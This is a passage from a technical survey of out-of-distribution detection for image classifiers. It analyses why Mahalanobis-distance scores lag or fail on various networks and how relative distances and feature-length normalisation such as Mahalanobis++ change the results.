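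The mechanism also does not guarantee that MD will beat logit scores. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN scored 96.7 against SVHN after tuning on SVHN images, while MD on the final features scored 93.92 without tuning. MD can still do worse than logit scores on small convolutional networks, even though these networks have useful low-variance directions.

Janiak and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the feature covariance on training images with those on OOD images, and found larger relative changes in models trained on small datasets than in heavily pretrained ones. If anything, this counts against the idea that pretraining strengthens the mechanism by making OOD images move farther, relative to the training variance, than they do in other networks. It isn't a direct test, because each set of images has its own eigenvectors, and the comparison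 doesn't track movement along the training directions that MD uses.

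## Why do distance scores lag on small networks, and does the number of classes explain it?

MD often does worse than MSP on small convolutional networks, probably partly because it sums squared deviations along every direction in the feature space, including many in which OOD images resemble in-distribution ones. Random variation in those directions can hide a difference in the others. The number of classes, $K$, might also matter, because it limits how many directions can separate the class means.

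### How MD dilutes a clear signal

Suppose ID features are Gaussian around their class means, with a shared covariance. Each of the $d$ terms in MD is then a squared standard normal variable, which has mean 1 and variance 2. The terms are independent, so MD has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. (Taking the minimum over classes changes little if the classes are well separated.) For a ResNet-18 with 512 features, the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is 32.

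If OOD images lay three standard deviations from a class mean in one direction and otherwise looked like ID images, a detector that used only this direction would have an AUROC of 97%. In the full MD, the shift adds 9 to a score with a standard deviation of 32, so the AUROC drops to about 58%.

More generally, let $S$ be the sum of the squared shifts over all directions, each measured in standard deviations. Treating both sets of scores as roughly Gaussian gives

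$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sqrt{4d+4S}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With 512 features, $S$ must be about 80 for an AUROC of 95%. A shift of nine standard deviations in one direction achieves that, and so does a shift of only 0.4 in every direction.

MD is therefore good at detecting images that differ slightly in many directions, but poor at detecting those that differ clearly in a few. If far-OOD images tend to be the first kind and near-OOD images the second, dilution would help explain why MD's average lead over MaxLogit comes almost entirely from far-OOD images.

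### Where near-OOD images differ

Ren and colleagues found this pattern on a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more filters in each layer, which they trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 images deviated more than the ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the two groups deviated by similar amounts on average, so the terms for those directions mostly added noise. MD's AUROC was 75.0.

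Keeping only the 76 highest-variance directions raised the AUROC to 79.7, the best result for any cutoff. Removing directions from the high-variance end instead lowered the AUROC. RMD, which needs no cutoff, scored 81.1.

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that low-variance directions contributed most to detecting SVHN, where the single-Gaussian distance matched the class-based MD. But when Ren and colleagues used the single-Gaussian distance to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, it scored only 52.9. (With the two datasets swapped, it scored 83.8.) Low-variance directions can therefore help detect SVHN's house numbers but be nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar objects.

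Comparing MD with Euclidean distance supports this, because Euclidean distance gives high-variance directions much more influence. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) tested both on two convolutional networks. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Network and training data | OOD data | Euclidean distance | MD |
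|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2 | 81.8 |

Rescaling by the covariance lowered performance by eight or nine points on near-OOD data. On SVHN, it lowered performance by two points on one network and raised it by almost seven on the other. The team trained only one network for each dataset, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

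Ren and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a simulation. They drew two classes from 1,024-dimensional Gaussians whose means differed only in the first feature. The OOD points lay eight standard deviations beyond the nearest class mean in that feature and matched the classes in the other 1,023. That shift adds 64 to the MD score, which has a standard deviation of 45, so the formula above predicts an AUROC of 83.4. They measured 83.1 for MD and 100 for RMD.

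### What the relative Mahalanobis distance cancels

RMD subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_0$, which describes all the training features together. This matrix splits exactly into the spread within classes and the spread between class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \Sigma_B, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c N_c\,(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top.$$

The vectors $\mu_c-\mu_0$, weighted by class size, add up to zero. They can therefore span at most $K-1$ directions.

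To see what RMD keeps, measure the features from $\mu_0$ and rescale them so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix. Then choose axes along the eigenvectors of the rescaled $\Sigma_B$. Its eigenvalue $b_j$ is the variance between class means in direction $j$, relative to the variance within classes. If $x_j$ and $m_{c,j}$ are the new coordinates of the input and of class mean $c$, then

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \min_c \sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[(x_j-m_{c,j})^2 - \frac{x_j^2}{1+b_j}\right].$$

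In a direction where all the class means coincide, $m_{c,j}$ and $b_j$ are both zero, so the two terms cancel. At most $K-1$ directions remain. The result follows from algebra alone and doesn't require Gaussian features.

RMD also gives less weight to directions that separate the classes only weakly. Expanding the brackets gives $x_j^2$ a coefficient of $b_j/(1+b_j)$, which is 0.91 if the class means vary ten times as much as the members of a class and 0.09 if they vary a tenth as much.

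The cancellation explains why point B in the earlier example had the same RMD score as a class mean (−0.69). Point B was unusual only along the second axis, where the class means coincide.

RMD thus removes both the noise and any useful signal in the shared directions. This fits the averages over Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet models, where RMD beats MD on near-OOD images but does slightly worse on far-OOD ones.

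### Does the number of cancelled directions predict the gain?

If the number of shared directions determined how much dilution harms MD, switching to RMD should help most on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where almost every direction cancels, and least on a base-size vision transformer for ImageNet-1k, where no direction has to cancel.

Zhang and colleagues' results let us check this on four kinds of ResNet. The last two columns show RMD's gain over MD in AUROC points.

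| Network and training data | Classes | Features | Share of directions that must cancel | Gain, near-OOD | Gain, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 512 | 98% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 512 | 81% | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 200 | 512 | 61% | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 2,048 | 51% | 21.6 | 12.1 |

The results contradict the prediction. The gain is smallest on CIFAR-10, where almost every direction cancels, and nearly constant across the other three datasets. MD starts from a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10, which leaves less room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why MD already does fairly well there.

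The prediction holds better for fine-tuned transformers. RMD was no better than MD on average across Janiak and colleagues' 12 ImageNet transformers. But it did much better than MD on their ViT-B/16 without fine-tuning, even though no direction had to cancel. Before fine-tuning, the class means probably differ little relative to the spread within each class. Many of the $b_j$ would then be small, and RMD would suppress those directions without cancelling them completely. So RMD keeps at most $K-1$ directions, and could keep far fewer.

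Dilution also can't account for MD's worst results, because extra noise in irrelevant directions can push the AUROC down towards 50 but never below it. On a torchvision ResNet-50, *MahaVar* reports an AUROC of 47.3 for MD on SSB-hard, which means that the OOD images tend to lie slightly closer to a class mean than the ID images do. The OOD images must therefore have smaller deviations in at least some directions.

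### What the final layer keeps

The final layer of a network with few classes discards most directions, so inputs like point B can't be detected from the logits. But the remaining directions are the ones the network learned to use for separating classes. If near-OOD images differ from the training data mainly in those directions, the logits keep most of the signal and little of the noise.

Small networks also often classify OOD images with low confidence, as with point A. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), a small convolutional network trained on three classes of handwritten digits reliably mapped pictures of clothing to its low-confidence region. Across the paper's datasets and architectures, softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99% as an OOD detector. MSP is therefore a stronger competitor on small networks than its reputation for overconfidence suggests.

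By contrast, the softmax probabilities of a base-size vision transformer for ImageNet-1k can together retain all the information in the features. If MSP does worse than MD on such a network, it is probably because MSP keeps only the largest probability.

The results in *MahaVar* for a torchvision ViT-B/16 support this. They are averages over the five ImageNet test sets.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
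|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.4 | 70.3 |
| MaxLogit | 77.5 | 65.0 |
| MSP | 81.0 | 65.4 |
| GEN | 84.7 | 59.6 |
| MD | 87.1 | 48.4 |

GEN uses the 100 largest softmax probabilities instead of only the largest, which closes more than half of the AUROC gap between MSP and MD and about a third of the FPR95 gap. The researchers tuned a GEN setting on OOD validation images. Energy and MaxLogit have lower AUROC than MSP, so the overall level of the logits doesn't help on this model.

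### Are there too few images per class?

Datasets with more classes usually have fewer training images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 and CIFAR-100 has 500, which might make the Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-100 less accurate.

Maciejewski and colleagues simulated this problem with two Gaussian classes of up to 2,000 features and an OOD cluster eight standard deviations from the nearer class. With 2,000 features and 1,000 training points per class, MD's AUROC was about 50%, no better than chance. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a sample with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80% with either 1,000 or 10,000 points per class. MD came closer to that score with 10,000.

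The dilution formula gives 76% for this set-up if the means and covariance are known exactly, so the rest of the fall to 50% comes from estimation error. But the smaller sample is an extreme case, because 2,000 points can't determine a covariance matrix for 2,000 features once the two class means have been subtracted, and the estimated matrix has no inverse.

Real classifiers have much more data for estimating the shared covariance, because it pools all the classes. A ResNet-18 on either CIFAR dataset has nearly 100 training images per feature (50,000 images for 512 features), and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k has more than 600. The class means are less certain on CIFAR-100, but estimating a mean from $n$ images adds about $d/n$ to the average MD. This is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, while the MD's standard deviation is 32. The smaller number of images per class therefore can't explain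 why MD does so much worse on CIFAR-100.

Estimating covariance does become a problem if each class gets its own matrix. Maciejewski and colleagues compared the distances of training and test images from their class mean, using a statistic that grows with the gap between the two groups. On the CIFAR-10 network, the statistic averaged 40.1 with a separate matrix for each class and 8.8 with a shared one. Euclidean distance, which needs no covariance matrix, gave 8.9. Sharing the matrix therefore removes most of the estimation problem, but a gap remains even for Euclidean distance. Part of that gap must come from the network, which places training images closer to their class mean than new images of the same class.

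### More classes hurt both kinds of score

Additional classes make MSP much less reliable. In experiments for *MOS* (2021), which proposes a detector for classifiers with many classes, MSP's FPR95 rose from 17.3% to 76.9% as the number of ImageNet training classes grew from 50 to 1,000, with the network architecture unchanged. One likely reason is that similar classes split the probability between them.

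*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives a related effect in a simple model with $K$ Gaussian classes, each with identity covariance. The class means all lie at distance $\alpha$ from the origin and $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ from one another, and the OOD data form another Gaussian centred at the origin. The score sums $e^{-\frac12\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2}$ over the classes, so a high value suggests an ID input.

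Let $A_\gamma$ be the average of this exponential when the input comes from a Gaussian centred at distance $\gamma$ from the class mean. An ID input contributes $A_0$ from its own class and $A_{\sqrt2\alpha}$ from each of the others. An OOD input contributes $A_\alpha$ from every class. The difference between the ID and OOD averages is therefore

$$D = A_0 - A_{\sqrt2\alpha} - K\,(A_\alpha - A_{\sqrt2\alpha}).$$

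$A_\gamma$ falls with distance, so the bracket is positive and each extra class reduces $D$. An OOD input in the middle is closer to each wrong class than an ID input is, so it gains more from each added class.

MD has a similar problem in this model. The more classes there are, the more likely an OOD input is to lie near one of their means by chance. With $\alpha = 8$, the average MD of OOD inputs exceeds that of ID inputs by about 39 for 10 classes, 24 for 100 and 12 for 1,000. Detection gets harder because this gap shrinks while the random variation in MD stays about the same. These equally spaced means require at least as many features as classes, so the model suits a ResNet-50 better than a base-size vision transformer.

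Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that having more classes doesn't favour distance scores. From ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1k, which use the same OOD sets, near-OOD AUROC fell by 7.3 points for MSP, 6.5 for MD and 5.6 for RMD, but the network also changed from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, with the same architecture and the same four far-OOD sets, far-OOD AUROC fell by 13 points for MSP and 20 for MD, so MD's disadvantage grew.

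### Does neural collapse make MD worse?

Late in training, classifiers tend towards a state called neural collapse. The features of each class converge to the class mean, and the means spread out evenly. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with these means, so the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

Shrinkage alone shouldn't hurt MD, which measures distances relative to the spread of the training features. If unseen ID images shrank onto the means too, OOD images would stand out even more. But MD works less well if training images shrink further than unseen ID images. For example, if unseen ID images have four times the variance of training images in every direction, their MD fluctuates four times as much, while a given OOD shift still adds the same amount.

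Ren and colleagues saw MD get worse during training in a way that fits this account. They trained a convolutional network to recognise bacteria from DNA sequences. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, its training accuracy rose from 88.6% to almost 100%, and its test accuracy from 82.2% to 85.7%. MD's AUROC fell from 66.2 to 53.1 over the same period, while RMD's improved and then levelled off. The researchers didn't measure collapse, so another kind of overfitting could also be responsible.

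The same thing happened on a pretrained transformer for this task. MD peaked at 77.5 early in fine-tuning but fell to 55.9 by the end of training, far below MSP's 72.0. This weakens Fort and colleagues' genomics result for pretrained transformers, because OOD sequences helped pick the checkpoint they used.

A more direct test is to make the classes tighter with CenterLoss, an extra training loss that pulls each feature vector towards its class centre. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Dropping CenterLoss raised the average AUROC over three OOD sets from 93.7 to 94.8 but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1%. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters leave less room between classes and distort the covariance matrix.

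This is weak evidence about MD. The network without CenterLoss was trained only once. Five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and the best of them reached 94.5, almost the same as the run without it. The score also came from a small extra network, trained on noise and SVHN images, that combined MD on length-normalised features with two other measures. On an ordinary ResNet-18 that Ray trained without CenterLoss, plain MD averaged 67.9 and MSP 86.7, so avoiding CenterLoss doesn't make MD work well.

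*MahaVar* uses neural collapse to help detect OOD images. If the class means are evenly spaced, an ID image should be close to one of them and about equally far from all the others, so its $K$ distances have a high variance. An OOD image that is far from every mean should have a lower variance. The MahaVar score combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes, using length-normalised features.

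The mathematics shows what this variance measures. With perfectly even class means of length $R$ and centred features of length one, the variance of the squared Euclidean distances is

$$\frac{4R^2\rho}{K-1},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. A low variance means that much of the vector points outside this space, into directions that don't separate the classes. This gives the score something in common with ViM.

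On networks with at least as many features as classes, the average share was higher for ID images than for OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset. OOD images therefore tend to move into the directions that the classes leave unused, even though these directions can also dilute MD.

A space with 768 dimensions can't hold 1,000 equally spaced class means, so the variance term should help less on a base-size vision transformer. Compared with MD on length-normalised features, it added 0.30 points of AUROC on a ViT-B/16, 1.19 on a ResNet-50 and 1.20 on a Swin-B with 1,024 features. These results fit the theory, but they cover only three networks, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers chose the weight of the variance term using OOD validation images.

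The gains are also small compared with how much MD's score varies between networks. Ordinary MD scored 87.1 on the ViT-B/16, where the class means can't be perfectly evenly spaced, but 66.5 on the ResNet-50, where they can. MD clearly doesn't need a feature space that could support complete neural collapse.

### The same classes with different results

In Ren and colleagues' experiments on the CIFAR datasets, MD's performance differs substantially between networks with the same classes, so the number of classes doesn't explain its poor results. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with the other CIFAR dataset as OOD data. The networks without fine-tuning have no MSP score because they have no CIFAR output layer.

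| Network | MD, CIFAR-100 as ID | RMD, CIFAR-100 as ID | MSP, CIFAR-100 as ID | MD, CIFAR-10 as ID | RMD, CIFAR-10 as ID | MSP, CIFAR-10 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 71.4 | 81.8 | – | 83.6 | 91.2 | – |
| ViT-B/16, not fine-tuned | 67.2 | 79.9 | – | 84.9 | 89.7 | – |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

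With the same 100 classes, MD is five points behind MSP on the Wide ResNet and two points ahead on the fine-tuned transformer. The two rows for ViT-B/16 are more informative because they share the same architecture, 100 classes and 768 features, and at least 669 directions must cancel in RMD in both. Yet fine-tuning raises MD by 27 points and turns RMD's lead of almost 13 points into a small deficit.

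Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help to distinguish the classes, or makes most features useful for telling ID from OOD images. Either would reduce dilution without changing $K$ or $d$. They didn't repeat their direction-by-direction analysis on the transformer, which would have tested this. The results for BiT, a pretrained convolutional network, don't show whether they are right, because the paper gives identical CIFAR-100 figures before and after fine-tuning, probably by mistake.

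Pretraining without fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem either. On CIFAR-100, MD scores lower on the pretrained ViT-B/16 than on the Wide ResNet trained from scratch. With RMD, the two score within about a point of each other, which suggests that the pretrained features contain about as much useful information but much more variation unrelated to the 100 classes.

MD on a small network can also be improved without retraining, by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, *MahaVar* reports that this raises MD's average AUROC over six OOD sets from 66.9 to 82.8, compared with 78.7 for MSP. On the torchvision ResNet-50, it raises MD from 66.5 to 87.1, compared with 81.6 for MSP. On the ViT-B/16, it adds less than one point.

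The weights, classes, number of features and training images stay the same in each case, so most of MD's deficit on these ResNets must come from variation in the lengths of their feature vectors. Neither the number of classes nor the number of features determines that variation.

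## Why does the Mahalanobis distance fail on some strong pretrained models?

SwinV2-B classifies better than the augreg ViT-B/16, yet MD's FPR95 on NINCO is 58.2 with SwinV2-B and 31.3 with the augreg model. Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. On SwinV2-B, these lengths vary far more than MD's Gaussian model allows, and MD scores short vectors as in-distribution.

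### How long should Gaussian features be?

Suppose that the features $z$ of one class are Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Their average squared length is then $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance over all directions. A lemma limits how often the squared length strays from this average by $\epsilon$ or more:

$$P\Big(\big|\,\lVert z\rVert^2 - (\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2)\,\big| \ge \epsilon\Big) \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lVert z\rVert^2)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\lVert z\rVert^2) = 2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu.$$

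Nearly all vectors in a class should have a length close to $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}$, because the squared length is a sum over many independent directions and high and low terms largely cancel out. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If each had a variance of 1 and the class mean had a squared length of 1,024, the squared length would average 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78. The length itself would be about 45.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, or 2%.

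Real covariance matrices are less even than this, and feature lengths vary more if a few directions hold most of the variance. Müller and Hein therefore simulated features from Gaussians with the class means and shared covariance they had fitted to SwinV2-B. The simulated lengths stayed close to their average. The lengths of the real training features varied much more, both within and between classes, and some real features were far longer than any simulated ones.

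In any class, Gaussian or not, the average squared length equals the squared length of the class mean plus the total variance of the class. The simulation used the real class means, so if average squared length differs more between the real classes than between the simulated ones, the extra difference must come from the real classes' total variances. Some classes are therefore more spread out than others, which contradicts the assumption of one shared covariance.

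In the same comparison on four ViT-B/16 models with different training recipes, lengths varied widely on three models, but on the augreg model they were roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

### Heavy tails and unequal classes

Müller and Hein also subtracted the class mean from each training vector and compared the resulting values along three directions with a normal distribution. SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B/16 had many more extreme values than a normal distribution would, but the augreg model's values matched it closely.

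These plots combine all 1,000 classes. A mixture of Gaussian classes with different variances also has heavy tails, so the plots can't show whether the individual classes are non-Gaussian or just differ in variance. The wide variation in lengths within classes is better evidence against Gaussian classes.

To measure how unequal the classes are, the researchers compared each class's own covariance $\Sigma_c$ with the shared one:

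$$A_c = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_c u)^2\big] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2) + (\operatorname{tr}A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}.$$

The matrix $A_c$ rescales the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. For a random direction $u$, the number $u^\top A_c u$ is the rescaled variance of class $c$ in that direction minus 1. The deviation score is the average of its square over all directions and classes, and it would be zero if the classes had exactly the same covariance.

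The score is 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B/16 and 0.05 for the augreg model. The square roots of these scores show that the variance of a class in a given direction typically differs from the shared variance by about 51%, 49% and 22%, respectively. With 1,300 Gaussian images per class, sampling error would produce a score of only about 0.0015, so it can't explain these differences.

### How short features pass as familiar

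On SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors get a higher Mahalanobis distance, whether they are in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Müller and Hein found the same correlation on a ConvNeXt and a CLIP transformer, but not on the augreg model.

Some algebra shows where the correlation comes from. If we multiply a feature vector by a factor $\alpha$, its squared distance to the mean of class $c$ becomes

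$$\alpha^2 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\alpha\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The first term dominates when $\alpha$ is large, so very long vectors always get a high score. When $\alpha$ is zero, only the last term remains, which is the distance from the class mean to the origin. If any class mean lies close enough to the origin, the detector classifies a vector of zeros as familiar.

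For example, with 1,024 Gaussian features, ID images have an average MD of 1,024, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them is near 1,100. Suppose that, after whitening, a class mean is at a squared distance of 600 from the origin, and an OOD image is at a squared distance of 1,300 from this mean, in a direction perpendicular to the mean vector. If the image's feature vector is multiplied by $\alpha$, its squared distance from the mean becomes $600(1-\alpha)^2 + 1300\alpha^2$. At its original length, the image scores 1,300 and the detector flags it. Shrinking the vector also shrinks its perpendicular deviation. The image scores 475 at half the length and 600 at zero length, so the detector accepts it in both cases.

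A score of 475 is very unusual, since it lies 12 standard deviations below the ID average. But MD flags only high scores, so it classifies an input that is unusually close to a class mean as ID.

Müller and Hein ran this test on real features. They multiplied the SwinV2-B features of the NINCO images by a range of factors and left the ID features unchanged. Doubling the lengths brought FPR95 down to zero. Halving them raised it to about 100%, and it stayed there down to a factor of zero.

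This shows that feature length alone can decide the outcome on SwinV2-B, but OOD images often don't have short features. Across a range of models, the researchers found that NINCO images tend to have longer features than ImageNet-1k images, which should help MD. They report that many OOD images have fairly short features on SwinV2-B and that MD accepts these, but short features can't be the whole explanation for natural photographs.

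Widely spread ID classes probably contribute as well. Their images have a high MD, which raises the threshold needed to accept 95% of all ID images. OOD images whose features have ordinary length can then fall below the threshold and be accepted. Consistent with this, the ID images that MD rejected on SwinV2-B came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. A random 5% of the ImageNet-1k validation set, which has 50 images per class, would cover about 920. An inflated threshold would also explain why MD is much worse than MaxLogit on this model by FPR95 but slightly better by AUROC.

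### Dividing by the length

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ computes the class means and shared covariance from normalised training features, and normalises each test image's features in the same way. It needs no retraining and has no settings to tune.

The table shows its effect on the average FPR95 over their 44 ImageNet-1k models, and the effect of the same step on RMD's average FPR95.

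| Test sets | MD | Mahalanobis++ | RMD | RMD, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| Near-OOD | 62.5 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| Far-OOD | 29.1 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 29.3 |
| NINCO only | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |

Normalisation improves MD on 41 of the 44 models. Mahalanobis++ beats MaxLogit on all 44 and GEN on 43, whereas MD beat MaxLogit on 36. The results change most on near-OOD images, where MD was half a point behind MaxLogit and Mahalanobis++ is nine points ahead. Much of MD's apparent weakness on these images was therefore a problem with feature lengths.

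Performance also varies less between models with Mahalanobis++. Its FPR95 ranges from 17.7 to 52.5, compared with 19.7 to 95.5 for MD. MD did worst on the ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, where Mahalanobis++ reduces FPR95 from 95.5 to 44.5. That loss compares only the directions of feature vectors, so it does not keep their lengths even. KNN also ignores length, which helps explain why it worked on this network when MD did not.

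Convolutional networks benefit more than transformers. Their average falls from 45.8 to 36.4, while the transformers' average falls from 40.0 to 33.6. Both kinds of network can therefore have uneven lengths.

The next table gives the deviation score and the FPR95 on NINCO, before and after normalisation, for nine base-size models. The CLIP model was pretrained on image–caption pairs and ImageNet-12k, and the others on ImageNet-21k.

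| Model | Deviation, before | Deviation, after | MD | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/16, MIIL | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2 | 35.4 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 48.7 | 28.8 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
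| DeiT3-B/16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |

Normalisation lowers SwinV2-B's result from 58.2 to 31.3, the same as plain MD on the augreg model. It also makes SwinV2-B's class variances more equal, and the ID images that the detector rejects now come from 728 classes instead of 634, which closes about a third of the gap to random rejection.

Feature lengths also explain most of the gap between augreg and augreg2. Plain MD is 38.5 points worse on augreg2 than on augreg, while Mahalanobis++ is 10.2 points worse. Over all five test sets, the gap between the best and worst of the five ViT-B/16 recipes pretrained on ImageNet-21k is 28.5 points with MD and 10.7 with Mahalanobis++.

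But the deviation score is a poor predictor of which models MD fails on. ConvNeXtV2-B has one of the highest scores in the table and the lowest FPR95 with plain MD, and EVA02-B is similar. The augreg2 model has the worst FPR95 of the nine, but its score is well below theirs. Unequal class variances may hurt MD on SwinV2-B, but MD does very well on other models with nearly the same inequality. The biggest gap in the explanation is that it doesn't identify which kind of variation harms MD.

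Normalisation did not help three models. Two are the base-size and large augreg transformers, whose FPR95 over the five test sets rose from 25.7 to 28.3 and from 21.0 to 23.9. If uneven lengths are the problem, models with even lengths should gain nothing from normalisation, so these exceptions support that explanation. The fit isn't perfect, because the explanation predicts no change and both models got worse by almost three points, probably because their lengths carry a little useful information. The augreg training recipe doesn't by itself determine whether normalisation helps, since the tiny and small augreg transformers improved by 7.5 and 5.0 points.

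The third exception is the ordinary ResNet-50, which rose from 49.5 to 52.0. It improved by 10 points on near-OOD images but got 11 points worse on far-OOD images. Length seems to be a useful signal for far-OOD images on that network, and normalisation removes it.

On CIFAR-100, normalisation lowered MD's average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5 to 44.1. The improvement was about seven points on both supervised ViTs and on the ResNet-18, but only two on the ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, normalisation lowered MD's FPR95 on the ResNet-18 from 69.5 to 46.2, which is still worse than MaxLogit's 40.3. Feature lengths are therefore not the only reason MD can do worse than other detectors on small networks.

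Normalisation alone doesn't make a good detector. KNN and Mahalanobis++ use the same normalised features, yet on the base-size augreg model KNN has an FPR95 of 54.3, compared with 28.3 for Mahalanobis++. Since both methods discard the feature lengths, the difference must come from something else, such as KNN's lack of rescaling by the covariance or its choice of $k$.

### Why plain black images can look familiar

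The synthetic images that Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced are the clearest case of short features. A single-colour image produces little activity in the network, and on most models its feature vector is short. MD then accepts the image because, as the rescaling test showed, it accepts anything near the origin.

On SwinV2-B, MD fails on 10 of the 17 synthetic sets and Mahalanobis++ fails on none. Mahalanobis++ also reduces the number of failures from 14 to none on the base-size CLIP transformer and from 17 to none on the MIIL model. Across the 39 models for which Müller and Hein give these counts, it reduces the average from 9.1 failures to 3.3 and raises the number of models with no failures from 4 to 19.

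Normalisation barely changes the results for some models. A ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1k alone goes from 16 failed sets to 15, and a DeiT3-B/16 trained the same way goes from 14 to 15. Normalised vectors all have the same length, so these failures must come from their direction. On these networks, the features of a plain or noisy image apparently point close enough to some class for the detector to accept the image. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the ConvNeXt-B fails no sets after normalisation and the DeiT3-B/16 fails three, so pretraining seems to reduce the failures that come from direction.

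Uneven lengths might also explain why MD failed on the 74 CLIP models in the earlier study by Müller and Hein, since CLIP's loss depends only on angles and doesn't directly constrain lengths. In the later comparison, normalisation lowered FPR95 from 43.2 to 28.1 on the base-size CLIP model, but that model had extra labelled training, so we can't tell from this result whether normalisation would make MD work on the 74 earlier models.

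### How much of the length should a detector keep?

Plain MD keeps the full length of a vector and Mahalanobis++ discards it. Janiak and colleagues introduced an adjustable version, which also allows anything in between:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

The direction stays the same and the length becomes $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$, nothing changes, and with $\beta = 1$, every vector has length 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 16 end up with lengths 2 and 4, so the difference shrinks. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates differences in length, while with a $\beta$ above 1 the longest vectors become the shortest.

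Each value of $\beta$ requires refitting the means and covariance. Janiak and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and found that the best value differed widely between models and between OOD test sets.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which OOD images will turn up, so the choice has to rely on ID images. For each $\beta$, the team calculates one number $P(\beta)$ from held-out training images, which combines the local dimension of the features with how quickly the within-class variances fall off. Plotted against $\beta$, this number usually rises and then falls, though on some models it does the opposite. The rule picks the value inside the range at which $P$ lies farthest from the average of its two end points:

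$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{-2<\beta<2}\;\left|\,P(\beta) - \frac{P(-2)+P(2)}{2}\,\right|.$$

If the curve has no clear turning point, the rule takes the $\beta$ with the highest $P$.

This heuristic selects a peak on some models and a trough on others, without deciding beforehand which should be better. Across models, a lower $P$ goes with better detection, yet within most models the rule chooses the highest $P$. The researchers point out that these two relationships don't have to agree, but the mismatch makes it harder to explain why the rule works.

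The gains are modest. The table gives the average FPR95 over the five ImageNet test sets for the 12 transformers in the main comparison and for the full set of 21, which includes models not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

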